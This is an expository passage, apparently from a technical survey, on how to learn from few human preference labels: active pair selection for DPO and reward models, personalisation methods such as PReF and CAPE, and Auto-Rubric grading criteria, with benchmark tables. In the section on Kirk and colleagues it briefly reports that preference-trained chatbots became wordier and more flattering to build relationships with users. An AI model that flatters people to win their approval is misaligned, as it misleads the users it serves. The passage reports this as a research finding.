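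The table shows the gain over the starting model in percentage points. The policy's score is an average over four benchmarks, and the reward model's score is from RewardBench 2. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model as noise.

| How the pair was chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
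| Most uncertain outcome | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that both look good | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One that looks good, one that looks bad | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest gap that still seems possible | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30, after judging them all | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large Qwen model's answer over a tiny one's | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse policy than choosing pairs at random, but a reward model about as good. Choosing pairs whose answers probably differed in quality improved both. Selected this way, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons trained a better policy than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed more, about 40,000 comparisons, to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

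A pair of answers can therefore be worth labeling for a reward model but a poor training example for DPO. A reward model may learn something new from two strong answers that differ in one subtle way. DPO uses the same pair to change how the policy writes, and it learns less from that slight difference than from the contrast between a good answer and a bad one.

The DeepMind algorithm avoids this trade-off because it has a separate reward model. It sends uncertain pairs to the rater, and the reward model learns from the labels, so one label improves its scoring of many answers. The policy also trains on the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest out of the 16. These two answers have a large gap in score, and the rater may never have seen them as a pair. After each labelled batch, the policy trains on another 64 prompts without labels. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating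 the policy without a reward model, but the best version was only somewhat better than offline training.

This is probably the main reason why uncertainty worked for DeepMind and failed for DPO in ActiveUltraFeedback. It doesn't explain why the large-gap rule failed for Oh and colleagues, but two other differences may. First, their rule measures gaps with the policy's implied rewards. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the model it started from, so every implied reward is zero and there are no gaps to compare. ActiveUltraFeedback estimates quality with a reward model that learns from each batch of labels. Second, the 30 models in ActiveUltraFeedback range from very weak to strong, so real gaps in quality are easy to find. When one small model writes all the answers, they are likely to be more alike.

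The method in the last row of the table needs no judgements. It assumes that an answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters is always better than one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and the policy trained this way scored highest. For DPO on common subjects, a reliable gap in quality between the two answers seems to matter more than anyone's opinion of them. But the method also produced the worst reward model in the table, and its policies did much worse with two other training algorithms. It also can't teach a model what a particular person wants, since it uses no information about that person.

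### Choosing pairs for a reward model alone

If informative questions help a reward model, their effect should be easier to test on the reward model alone. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compared eight ways of choosing which pairs of answers to label. They kept the language model fixed, used it to turn each answer into a list of numbers, and trained a small network to score the answer from those numbers. Stronger reward models supplied the labels.

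The best method came from the statistics of experimental design. It is called D-optimal design and chooses the set of pairs that maximises the determinant of

Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

where d is the difference between the two answers' features and p is the predicted chance that one of them wins. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.05 for a pair that the model can predict with 95% confidence, so the method avoids obvious comparisons. The determinant rewards variety. Suppose there are two features, each pair differs in only one of them, and all the choices are equally close. Ten pairs that all differ in the same feature give a determinant of zero. A split of nine and one gives a value proportional to 9, and an even split gives one proportional to 25.

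Rules based only on even choices or only on varied features did worse than rules that combined both, and their results varied more between runs. D-optimal design was the most reliable on both datasets and for all three language models, which had 2 to 8 billion parameters. It also worked better when the researchers retrained the network after every 125 labels instead of every 1,000. Frequent retraining is practical because retraining the small network on 10,000 labels takes only a few minutes.

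A separate reward model can also learn from comparisons between answers to different prompts, such as whether a poem answers its prompt better than a summary answers another. In most cases, the reward model learned more per label from these comparisons. Standard DPO can't use them because the constant Z(x) cancels only when both answers have the same prompt.

Selection is also limited to the answers the policy writes. To widen that range, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a bonus to the training objective for answers unlike those in earlier comparisons. The policy then writes more unusual answers, and the rater judges whatever it produces. The researchers report better results than other exploration methods achieve with the same kind of training.

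### Stronger models and different judges

Oh and colleagues' more general explanation for their result is that modern language models learn so much before preference training that they need only a little steering, which a random sample of their own answers may already provide. ActiveDPO's smaller advantage on larger models supports this. But the DeepMind model still gained from chosen pairs, even though it was larger than any that Oh and colleagues tested. The policy in ActiveUltraFeedback was larger too. A stronger starting model may reduce the benefit of selection, but that can't explain the opposite findings. None of these experiments trained a policy close to the size of the leading models, so the effect at that scale is unknown.

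Weak judges don't explain the conflict either. If poor labels had hidden the benefit of selection, it should have appeared with better judges. But random pairs did better than selected ones in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge, by 3 to 19 points.

The choice of judge affects how far to trust the positive results. Asghari and colleagues measured success with the same simulated rater that supplied the labels, so some of the measured gain could come from learning the rater's quirks. They also report win rates without a separate test of general ability. A collapse into empty answers is unlikely, because their example answers are coherent and the rater was a much larger model than the policy. A more direct test of the dispute would run both selection rules with and without a separate reward model, and use one judge for the labels and another for the results.

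### What theory allows

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, show mathematically when choosing pairs can save the most labels. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the scanner example, and that the goal is to predict the preferred answer in every pair. Many earlier methods label the pair whose score difference is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun point out that this can waste labels, because a difference that probably lies between 1 and 5 is very uncertain even though the winner is already clear. If the difference probably lies between −0.2 and 0.3, either answer could win, despite the much smaller uncertainty.

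Their rule chooses the pair with the largest

(half-width of the confidence interval) − |estimated difference|

This is positive only if the interval includes zero, so the algorithm stops asking about a pair once it knows the winner.

They work through a case with d features and d pairs, each of which depends on one feature. In all but one pair, the better answer leads by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. In the last pair it leads by only ε. Finding the winner takes a number of labels proportional to one over the square of the lead. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, an easy pair needs 1 unit of labels and the hard pair needs 100. The older method spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair gets 100 units, or 10,000 in total. The new rule needs 99 + 100 = 199. In general, ignoring constants and logarithms, the totals are

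d/ε² for the older method, and d + 1/ε² for the new one.

The new method needs roughly one-fiftieth as many labels because there is one hard pair among many easy ones. If all the pairs were equally close, both methods would need about the same number of labels. The goal is also demanding, because half of the new method's labels go to a single nearly tied pair.

Zhao and Jun also give a slower algorithm with a guarantee for any set of pairs, and show that the main term in its label count is close to a theoretical lower limit. The term is within a factor of about 1.2 of that limit if no pair's scores differ by more than 2, and within a factor of 19 if they differ by up to 5. The guarantee currently has little practical use because, by the paper's formula, the algorithm's warm-up phase alone would take more than 100 million labels for 100 features.

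The simpler rule worked in a test on a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, the only test of selection here that used human labels directly. The researchers kept the language model fixed and trained a linear reward on its features, in batches of 50 labels. Over 50 runs, reward models trained with the rule predicted people's choices more accurately than those trained with random selection or four other methods. They were also better at picking the best of eight new answers, although their lead over D-optimal design was small and some of the differences could be due to chance. The experiment didn't train a policy, so it supports using the rule to choose questions for a reward model but doesn't show how much the finished chatbot would improve.

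### Still too many answers for one expert

Even the efficient methods need far more answers than a single expert could reasonably give. At one minute per comparison, 20,000 comparisons would take 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work. If the expert answered 64 at a time and waited for the models to update, the work would take over 300 sessions. ActiveUltraFeedback needed only 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons to train a good policy, but those would still take two to four weeks. ActiveDPO comes closest to a realistic workload, since an expert could label one round of 50 pairs in under an hour, but it needs several rounds and was tested on two narrow tasks.

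Labeling the answers takes expertise as well as time. The prompts in the DeepMind experiment range from programming to reading comprehension, and no one person is an expert in all of them.

The tenfold saving also does not carry over to such small numbers. The DeepMind reward model starts with random scoring networks, and their disagreement helps with choosing answers only after they have learned from some labels. Selection among just 15 answers from one user therefore has to rely on what a system has already learned from other people, as the next section describes. In a later experiment with written feedback, choosing which samples to show the expert did not help.

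## Adapting a language model to one person with 5 to 20 answers

A chatbot that learns from everyone's preferences at once has to compromise. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A single reward model that always picks the same answer satisfies at most 51% of them. A separate reward model for each person would avoid this, but each person would have to answer hundreds of questions.

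PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization) needs far fewer answers from each new user. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) first use many other people's choices to learn which qualities of a response matter to people. They then need a new user's answers only to estimate how much that user cares about each quality.

### Learning base functions from many users

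PReF gives answer y to prompt x this score for user i:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ₁(x, y) + λ_i2 φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y)

Each φ is a base function shared by all users. Each user has their own weights λ, which can be negative. This is the weighted sum from the scanner example, except that a neural network learns the criteria from data. The experiments used six or eight base functions.

Suppose there are two base functions, one for formality and one for length, and answer A is 1 point more formal than answer B and 0.5 points shorter. For a user with weights of 2 for formality and 1 for length, A scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 higher than B, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 82% chance that this user picks A. For a user with weights of −1 and 1, the same base functions score A 1.5 lower than B, and the chance is 18%.

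To learn the functions, PReF needs pairs of answers that several people have judged, with a record of which answer each person chose. Training has two steps.

1. **Find starting values.** The researchers put the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the J patterns whose weighted sums come closest to reproducing the table. If half the users always chose the more formal answer and the other half never did, one pattern would explain everything. The result is a set of starting weights for each user and starting values for each pair, and the network learns to predict those values from the text.
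2. **Refine them.** Further training adjusts the network and the users' weights together, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.

The refinement is unstable on its own because it multiplies two unknowns, the base functions and the weights. Doubling every base function and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged, so the values can drift to extremes. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large weights. When they left out either the penalty or the SVD, the results varied much more from one training run to the next.

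### Finding a new user's weights

For a new user, the base functions stay fixed and only the J weights are unknown. Finding them is ordinary logistic regression. The algorithm picks the λ that minimises

−Σ log P(user's answer) + (β/2)‖λ‖²

where the sum runs over the user's answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has a single best solution, so the instability of the training stage doesn't arise.

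To choose the next question, the algorithm looks for the pair whose score difference it knows least about. Let d be the difference between two answers' base-function values, and p the predicted chance that the user prefers one of them. The algorithm picks the pair with the largest

√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + βI

and the sum in H runs over the questions the user has already answered. This is close to ActiveDPO's rule from the previous section, but it gives less credit to past answers that the model could easily predict. Suppose β is 1 and the user has answered four questions about formality, all of them close calls, and none about length. A new question about formality scores 0.71 and a similar one about length scores 1, so the algorithm asks about length. If the model had been 95% sure of each of the four answers, the formality question would still score 0.92.

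Like the older methods that Zhao and Jun criticise, this rule can waste questions on pairs with a clear winner. That matters less here, because the aim is to learn all of a user's weights and there are only a few of them.

Once the weights are known, the system can personalise its answers without retraining the language model. It can steer the model's word choices as it writes, or generate many answers and pick the one with the highest score for that user.

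### Results with simulated users

Most of the tests used language models to simulate users. In the smaller dataset, called Attributes, each simulated user wanted answers with two traits, such as concise and formal. The traits came from seven qualities with two directions each, which gives 84 possible users.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
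| Variational preference learning (VPL) | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

VPL (2024) uses a network to compress a user's answers into a short list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input. PAL (2024) represents each user as a point in a space of possible answers and scores a model's answer by how close it is to that point. PReF and VPL tied after five answers and PReF led after 10, with margins of error of about two points.

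Shenfeld and colleagues call these figures AUC in their text but win rates in the table's caption. AUC is more likely, because the text describes testing how well each reward model judges unseen answers and discusses win rates only for the next experiment. If so, the figures measure how well the model predicted users' choices, not how often users preferred the personalised answers.

The test suited PReF well because every user's taste was a combination of a few shared qualities, as the method assumes, and there were more base functions than qualities. Seven ideal yes-or-no answers would be enough to tell the 84 users apart, since that takes only 6.4 bits of information, while five could distinguish at most 32 users. So it is unsurprising that most of the improvement came by the tenth answer.

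With answers to about 15 chosen questions, the model did as well as with answers to more than 40 random ones, a 2.7-fold reduction. The conflicting results on active selection in the previous section came from training whole language models, whereas here only six or eight numbers are unknown. The size of the reduction also agrees with the theory for weighted sums, in which choosing questions under Bradley–Terry noise means a constant factor fewer answers are needed.

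A larger test used profiles of 1,500 real people from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people around the world and chatbots. The participants had also written instructions for how they wanted a chatbot to behave. With those instructions in the prompt, a model's responses beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's win rate was 76.7% after five answers and 80.2% after ten. But those answers came from a language model playing the participants, and language models also judged which response each participant would have liked.

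### A study with 28 volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 people, using the base functions from the Attributes dataset. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. The algorithm chose the first 15 pairs and learned the volunteer's weights from them. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was the same answer revised for that volunteer. The volunteers weren't told when the test began.

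The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. If all 420 test comparisons had been independent, the interval would have been about half as wide, which suggests that the volunteers differed a lot. Some preferred the personalised answer almost every time, and others were close to indifferent. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT, and the published breakdown shows only 25 of them.

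To personalise an answer, the system generated many revisions with different combinations of traits and picked the one that best fitted the volunteer's weights. The study did not compare this revision with one picked without using the volunteer's choices. Some of the revisions may have been better for almost anyone, so we can't credit the whole 67% to what the system learned from the 15 answers.

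### The cost of the shared data

Learning from 15 answers per person depends on a much larger number of answers from simulated users. The Attributes dataset has 84 users who each judged the same 100 pairs, which makes 8,400 judgements. The PRISM version has about 110,000 judgements, with 50 simulated users judging each pair. People would need about 1,800 hours to make that many at one minute each.

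Collecting the shared data can still be worthwhile if there are enough users. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a reward model trained on one user's answers alone needed more than 500 answers, about 25 times as many as PReF. If PReF needs 20 answers and a separate model needs 500, PReF saves 480 answers per user, and after about 230 users it has saved as many answers as the shared data required. A company with millions of users would easily pass that point, but a hospital that wants to learn one surgeon's preferences would save answers only if suitable base functions already existed.

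The researchers used simulated people because hardly any two real participants in PRISM judged the same pair of answers. Participants wrote their own prompts, and SVD can find few patterns when each column of the table has only one entry. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that PReF's training data had exactly 50 simulated users for each of 1,809 pairs. The real data provided only about 27,000 comparisons, with no systematic overlap between users.

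Simulated users may also imitate real people poorly. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back to compare four chatbots, and had GPT-4o simulate each participant in a parallel experiment. Overall, the simulated users ranked the chatbots much as the real ones did, but they matched a participant's individual choices far less well than the participant's own repeated choices did. They were also much more alike than real users, which is a serious problem for a method that has to learn how people differ.

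### Users whose tastes the functions don't cover

Suppose a user wants every answer to name its sources, but none of the base functions measures this. If answers with sources also tend to be longer, the regression will give length a positive weight, and the system will write longer answers that still have no sources. As with patient comfort in the scanner example, asking more questions won't fix this.

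How much accuracy this costs depends on the share s of the user's taste that the base functions can explain, measured as a share of the variance in score differences between answers. If those differences follow a bell curve and the user never makes a mistake, the best possible pairwise accuracy is

1 − arccos(√s)/π

When the functions explain half of the variance, the limit is 75%. When they explain a quarter, it is 67%, and when they explain none, the model can do no better than chance.

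Adding base functions helps capture a missing taste only if enough people in the shared data have it. SVD keeps the patterns that explain the most choices, so a preference held by five users out of 1,500 is hard to distinguish from noise. Each extra function also adds a weight to estimate for every user. With 40 answers per user on the PRISM version, Shenfeld and colleagues gained little from using more than six functions. They suspect that some people in their volunteer study were indifferent to the personalised answers because the study used a narrow set of qualities.

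UserAlign (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*) avoids the problem by using no data from other users. It has a language model write 20 different answers to the user's question and represents each one with 64 numbers from a general text-embedding model. It then repeatedly asks the user to choose between the answer it currently ranks highest and the one that could still beat it by the most. It stops when no other answer could be much better.

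A few comparisons can't determine 64 weights, but they can pick one answer out of 20, which takes only 4.3 bits of information. The algorithm needs so few questions because it assumes that the user never makes a mistake, so one mistake can rule out the best answer. Each new request also needs a new set of comparisons.

### How many people should supply the shared data

Barreto and colleagues developed almost the same method as PReF at about the same time and called it a reward-feature model. (A third version, LoRe, also appeared in 2025.) Their main contribution is a formula for how much data the shared part needs. Suppose m raters each judge n pairs. With probability 1 − δ, the difference between a model's average error on this data and its average error across the whole population is at most

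(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_w/n + V_b))], with g = ln(2/δ)

V_w is how much the error varies from one question to the next for the same person, and V_b is how much the average error varies between people. Collecting more answers from the same raters shrinks only the V_w term, so the uncertainty about everyone else remains.

Suppose errors run from 0 to 1, V_w is 0.04, V_b is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. If 100 raters judge 100 pairs each, the limit is 0.043, and even an infinite number of answers from those raters would lower it only to 0.042. If 10,000 raters judge one pair each, the limit falls to 0.006. For the same total number of answers, the limit is therefore lowest with as many raters as possible. In practice, each rater has to answer several questions, because a single choice gives very little information about that person's weights.

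The experiments used 60,829 training examples and simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs. The model had to discover useful features itself. After 10 answers from a new rater, it predicted about 70% of that rater's choices. It did well with 30 answers and only slightly better with 50. There are 8,192 possible raters of this kind, so identifying one exactly would take at least 13 yes-or-no answers.

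Barreto and colleagues also trained a standard reward model on the same choices without identifying who had made them, then adjusted only its last layer for each new rater. This worked no better than leaving the model unadjusted. Developers who want to personalise a model later therefore need to record which rater gave each answer, which takes almost no extra effort when they collect the data.

On answers from raters it had trained on, the reward-feature model scored 61.6%, about the same as VPL's published 61.5%. The next test replaced the invented raters with existing reward models, with one held out each time as the new user. After 50 answers, the reward-feature model matched or beat the standard model in most cases.

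### Asking about the criteria directly

A system can ask users what they want instead of inferring it from their choices between answers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, which asks a new user about one criterion at a time, such as a conversational tone. The user replies on a scale from 1 (strongly avoid) to 5 (strongly prefer) or expresses no preference. Because there are six possible replies, each question can provide up to 2.6 bits of information, while a choice between two answers provides at most one.

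CAPE chooses among 15 criteria for each task, but a typical user cares about only two to four of them, so most random questions would reveal little. CAPE gets more from each reply by learning in advance which preferences tend to go together. In one example, when a user rejects a conversational tone, CAPE raises its estimate of the probability that the user wants formal definitions and asks about those next. If the user likes a conversational tone, CAPE asks about humour instead.

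The researchers tested this on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense questions. GPT-4.1 wrote each answer from the predicted preferences and also graded how well it suited the simulated user. On their scale, an answer written with no information about preferences scores 0% and one written with complete information scores 100%.

| Method | Questions asked | Medical | Maths | Social | Common sense |
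|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average user's preferences | 0 | 73% | 74% | 82% | 72% |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions | 5 | 71% | 76% | 71% | 55% |
| CAPE | 5 | 77% | 80% | 87% | 78% |

CAPE, with about 12,000 parameters, clearly beat the trained language model, which has 8 billion. In maths, the language model had learned to ask everyone the same questions. But CAPE could get most of its score by using the average user's preferences without asking anything, and five questions added only four to six points. Choosing the questions adaptively saved about one question compared with picking them at random, so most of the benefit of asking came from the learned connections between preferences.

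CAPE learns those connections from other users' complete profiles and needs about 4,000 of them for each subject. It also needs a list of criteria that people can understand and judge in the abstract, whereas PReF's users only have to recognise which answer they like. Bose and colleagues tested CAPE only on simulated users and acknowledge that real ones may be inconsistent or change their minds.

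### Tests on real people's choices

The gains shrink or disappear when the choices come from real people. Two groups tested these methods on the original PRISM labels, using people whose data was not used to learn the shared functions. The table shows pairwise accuracy. The last method comes from *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Rezk and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
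|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 64.5% | 64.2% |
| PReF | 62.7% | – |
| PAL | 62.5% | 61.4% |
| VPL | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| LoRe | 56.5% | 63.1% |
| LoRe, training weights and base functions in turn | 60.3% | – |
| Meta Reward Modeling | – | 64.9% |

PReF did slightly worse than a model that ignored who was answering. Rezk and colleagues had to change PReF to score single, unfinished answers, and the sparse data gave SVD a poor starting point, so this isn't quite a test of the original method. But most developers also have sparse data.

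A likely reason for these results is that a personalised model has to learn both what almost everyone likes and how one person differs. With few answers, PReF's penalty pulls a new user's weights towards zero, which means no preference at all, while the shared model has already learned the average taste. Cai and colleagues instead start every new user with the same learned weights, using the kind of meta-learning that helped the robot arm close windows and doors. Their method beat the shared model by 0.7 points on PRISM and by 1.2 points on summaries of Reddit posts, where each new user supplied 50 comparisons. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates the preferences that users share from those on which they differ.

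Personalisation can help much more when people differ in a simple way. Rezk and colleagues tested this on a version of the Reddit task with two-way preferences about style. LoRe beat the shared model by 9 points and PAL by 13, but PReF still scored below the shared model.

Average accuracy can be good even when a model predicts some people's preferences badly. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues report accuracy below 50% for the worst-served tenth of users, even with their own method (38%), and suggest that existing methods struggle with unusual tastes. Some of this must be chance, because if a model were 65% accurate for everyone and each person had ten test questions, the worst tenth would still score about 37%. The Reddit data is better evidence that accuracy really differs between users, because each person has well over a thousand test questions and accuracy still drops sharply for the hardest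 users. Those users may have unusual tastes or may just be inconsistent.

The largest test with people judging finished chatbots is the one by Kirk and colleagues. Two years after the original study, the 530 returning participants talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt
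- the standard model after DPO training on all the PRISM participants' choices
- a version with the same training plus a personal setting, which the researchers learned from the participant's own choices as a weighted sum of shared components

People preferred both of the trained models to the other two. The personal setting was only marginally better than training on everyone's choices, even though participants had each given about 45 ratings in the original study, far more than PReF's 15 answers. Their tastes may have changed in the two years since, which would make the personal setting less useful. Training on everyone's choices may also personalise the model to some extent, because people with different preferences tend to ask different questions. Both trained models gave wordier, more flattering responses that did more to build a relationship with the user. People favoured this in short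 conversations, but Kirk and colleagues worry about its long-term effects.

For larger language models, putting a user's past examples in the prompt may work better than learning weights. Rezk and colleagues had models write titles for researchers' abstracts and scored the titles by their word overlap with the real ones. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.5 without personalisation and 46.0 with the best personalised reward model, which did no better than a shared reward model. The same model scored 48.9 with eight relevant examples of the author's preferences in the prompt.

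Barreto and colleagues got the opposite result. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given ten of an invented rater's choices. But these raters had arbitrary combinations of tastes, such as liking adverbs and disliking synonyms. A language model's training data probably includes many authors with consistent styles and few people who choose answers by the number of adverbs.

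## Turning 70 labelled comparisons into written grading criteria

A developer can have a language model work out the reasons behind past choices and write them up as a rubric, a list of criteria for grading outputs. A language-model judge then reads this rubric, instead of the past choices themselves, before comparing two answers.

In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) used their system, Auto-Rubric, to turn 70 labelled comparisons into a rubric of written grading criteria. With the rubric, an 8-billion-parameter judge got a slightly higher average score than a Skywork reward model built on the same language model and trained on 26 million comparisons. But the judge already scored about the same as the Skywork model without a rubric.

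### From a choice to a criterion

Auto-Rubric works through the comparisons in batches of ten.

1. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized language model, reads a prompt, two answers and the label, and proposes criteria that would explain the choice.
2. The model judges the same pair again using those criteria. If it picks the wrong answer, it revises them, up to ten times.
3. An algorithm pools the new criteria with those from earlier batches and keeps a small, varied set.

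At the end, the model sorts the roughly 60 remaining criteria under five headings, with four checks under each.

With human labels, the first criteria reproduced 86% of the choices, and revision raised this to 96%. Matching the labels is a weaker test than it looks, because a criterion unrelated to quality still matches a single label half the time, and the model gets several attempts.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method with a stricter check. It also has a model propose criteria for each pair, but then groups similar criteria, keeps one from each group and tests it on every comparison. A criterion stays only if it gets more comparisons right than wrong. With 70 labels, a useless criterion would match 70% of them by luck less than once in a thousand tries.

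For its third step, Auto-Rubric turns each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then adds criteria one at a time, choosing the one that most increases the coding rate:

½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

Here n is the number of criteria, the columns of E are their lists of numbers, and ε is a tolerance, set at 0.5. The determinant rewards variety, as in D-optimal design. If every column is scaled to unit length, a single criterion gives a value of 0.80. Adding a second criterion with an unrelated meaning raises the value to 1.10, while adding a copy of the first leaves it at 0.80. With two unrelated criteria already in the set, adding a copy of either lowers the value from 1.10 to 1.07, because n increases but the copy adds no new meaning.

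### Why it stopped at 70 pairs

In the sixth batch, the gain in coding rate fell below zero. The algorithm stops after two batches in a row with too little gain, so it stopped after the seventh batch, at 70 pairs. Xie and colleagues conclude that a small set of criteria governs human preferences and that the remaining 98.5% of the dataset mostly repeats them.

The stopping rule detects when new criteria resemble old ones in meaning, but doesn't measure whether the judge has stopped improving. The stopping point also depends on the tolerance ε. Rare criteria are easy to miss. A criterion that decides one comparison in 200 has a 70% chance of not coming up in 70 random pairs. This may not matter much for general chat, because the scores varied by less than half a point when Xie and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times with different pairs.

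Auto-Rubric's pairs were drawn at random from an existing dataset, so earlier labels had no influence on which pair came next. The labels came from the dataset's ordinary annotators or, in a second version, from GPT-4. The GPT-4 version scored only 0.2 to 1.2 points lower on average with the three main judges. Auto-Rubric is therefore evidence about learning from a few answers, but not about choosing which questions to ask or learning from experts.

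Two later papers apply similar ideas to image generators. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) looks for hard pairs, which brings it closer to choosing its questions. It also learns a weight for each criterion, so its rubric is a weighted sum like the one in the scanner example. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) still proposes and checks criteria, and uses the judge's choices as a training reward.

### What the judge could do without labels

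The table shows average scores on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The hand-written prompt comes from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, and contains general grading instructions.

| What the judge was given | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 81.84 | 82.95 | 82.47 | 87.04 | 86.33 |
| Five labelled examples | 79.32 | 80.66 | 81.49 | 85.39 | 85.15 |
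| Hand-written prompt | 82.25 | 82.91 | 82.92 | 88.48 | 87.77 |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 84.45 | 85.55 | 83.54 | 89.15 | 87.75 |
| Auto-Rubric, 70 human labels | 84.60 | 84.57 | 86.26 | 89.30 | 88.85 |

Random guessing would average about 44 on these tests. With no labels, Qwen3-8B, the judge, scored 38 points above that, and the rubric added 2.8 more. About 93% of the final advantage over guessing was therefore present without the rubric.

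Scores also depend on the judge model. Llama-3.1-8B is the same size as Qwen3-8B but a much weaker judge. It averaged 59.4 with no rubric and 61.8 with the rubric that raised Qwen3-8B to 84.6. Qwen3-235B with no labels beat Qwen3-8B with the rubric.

The judge's ability comes partly from human preferences, which developers use to tune such models after training them on ordinary text. Findeis and colleagues think these preferences are probably very similar to the ones in general chat datasets. The 70 labels thus build on a much larger number that other people supplied earlier.

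Even the extra 2.8 points may not all come from the labels. Qwen3-32B wrote the rubric, so the smaller judge could be benefiting from the larger model's knowledge. The hand-written prompt, which used none of the 70 labels, scored only 0.8 to 3.3 points below Auto-Rubric, depending on the judge. The experiments don't include a rubric that Qwen3-32B wrote without the labels, which would be a cleaner control.

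The form of the information also matters. Five raw examples made every judge in the table worse, even though criteria drawn from the same kind of data improved them all. Examples did help in the earlier experiment on writing titles for abstracts, but those examples came from the author whose style the model had to match.

The benefit of Auto-Rubric's extra steps is less certain. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.15 points higher than Inverse Constitutional AI, which is less than the variation between runs. It scored about a point lower on Qwen3-14B and nearly three points higher on Qwen3-32B.

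### The comparison with Skywork

The Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B averaged 81.98, almost the same as the untrained judge. The claim that 70 labels can replace 26 million is misleading because the judge matched Skywork on this average without any labels.

Xie and colleagues emphasise RewardBench 2, where they report 80.91 for Qwen3-8B with the rubric and 78.20 for Skywork. These figures appear to be different kinds of average. Malik and colleagues define the official score as the plain average of the benchmark's six groups of questions, but Auto-Rubric's totals match an average over all the prompts, which gives more weight to the large groups on safety and staying on topic, where scores are high. Averaged over all the prompts, Skywork scores about 84.4, more than three points above the rubric. This raises Skywork's average over the four benchmarks to about 83.5, which leaves Auto-Rubric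 only one point ahead.

The strongest Skywork model, based on Llama and trained on 40 million comparisons, averaged 90.93. Every judge in the table scored lower, including one with 235 billion parameters, so training on a large dataset still gave higher accuracy than any rubric did.

### What the labels changed

In Xie and colleagues' breakdown of RewardBench 2 results for Qwen3-32B, the rubric raised accuracy by 25 points on questions with several equally good answers, by 10 on safety and by 9 on factual accuracy. It added less than one point on maths and on staying on topic. On RM-Bench's hard chat pairs, where the wrong answer is more polished, accuracy rose from 37%, which is worse than chance, to 51%, which is about chance.

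The labels seem mainly to have changed what the judge focused on. The finished rubric calls for verifying names, numbers and dates, following explicit instructions exactly, cutting filler, answering every part of the question and keeping to the requested tone. A good editor could have written most of this without seeing the labels. Seventy binary labels hold at most 70 bits of information, while the rubric is several hundred words long, so nearly all of its content must come from the language model and the texts it compared.

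### Training a policy with the rubric

A judge with a rubric can label as many new pairs as a developer can afford. Xie and colleagues used their judge to label pairs of answers to WildChat prompts, which come from real chatbot conversations, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the labelled pairs with DPO. The table shows win rates on two chat benchmarks.

| Source of the DPO labels | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
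|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.3% | 42.8% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Skywork | 55.1% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 54.2% | 57.0% | 42.8% | 42.2% |

Judges tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, so the adjusted figures estimate the win rate without that advantage. The policy trained with Skywork's labels was ahead on both benchmarks before adjustment, but afterwards the policy trained with Auto-Rubric's labels led by 6.7 points on Arena-Hard and 0.7 on AlpacaEval. This fits the rubric's emphasis on clear, concise answers.

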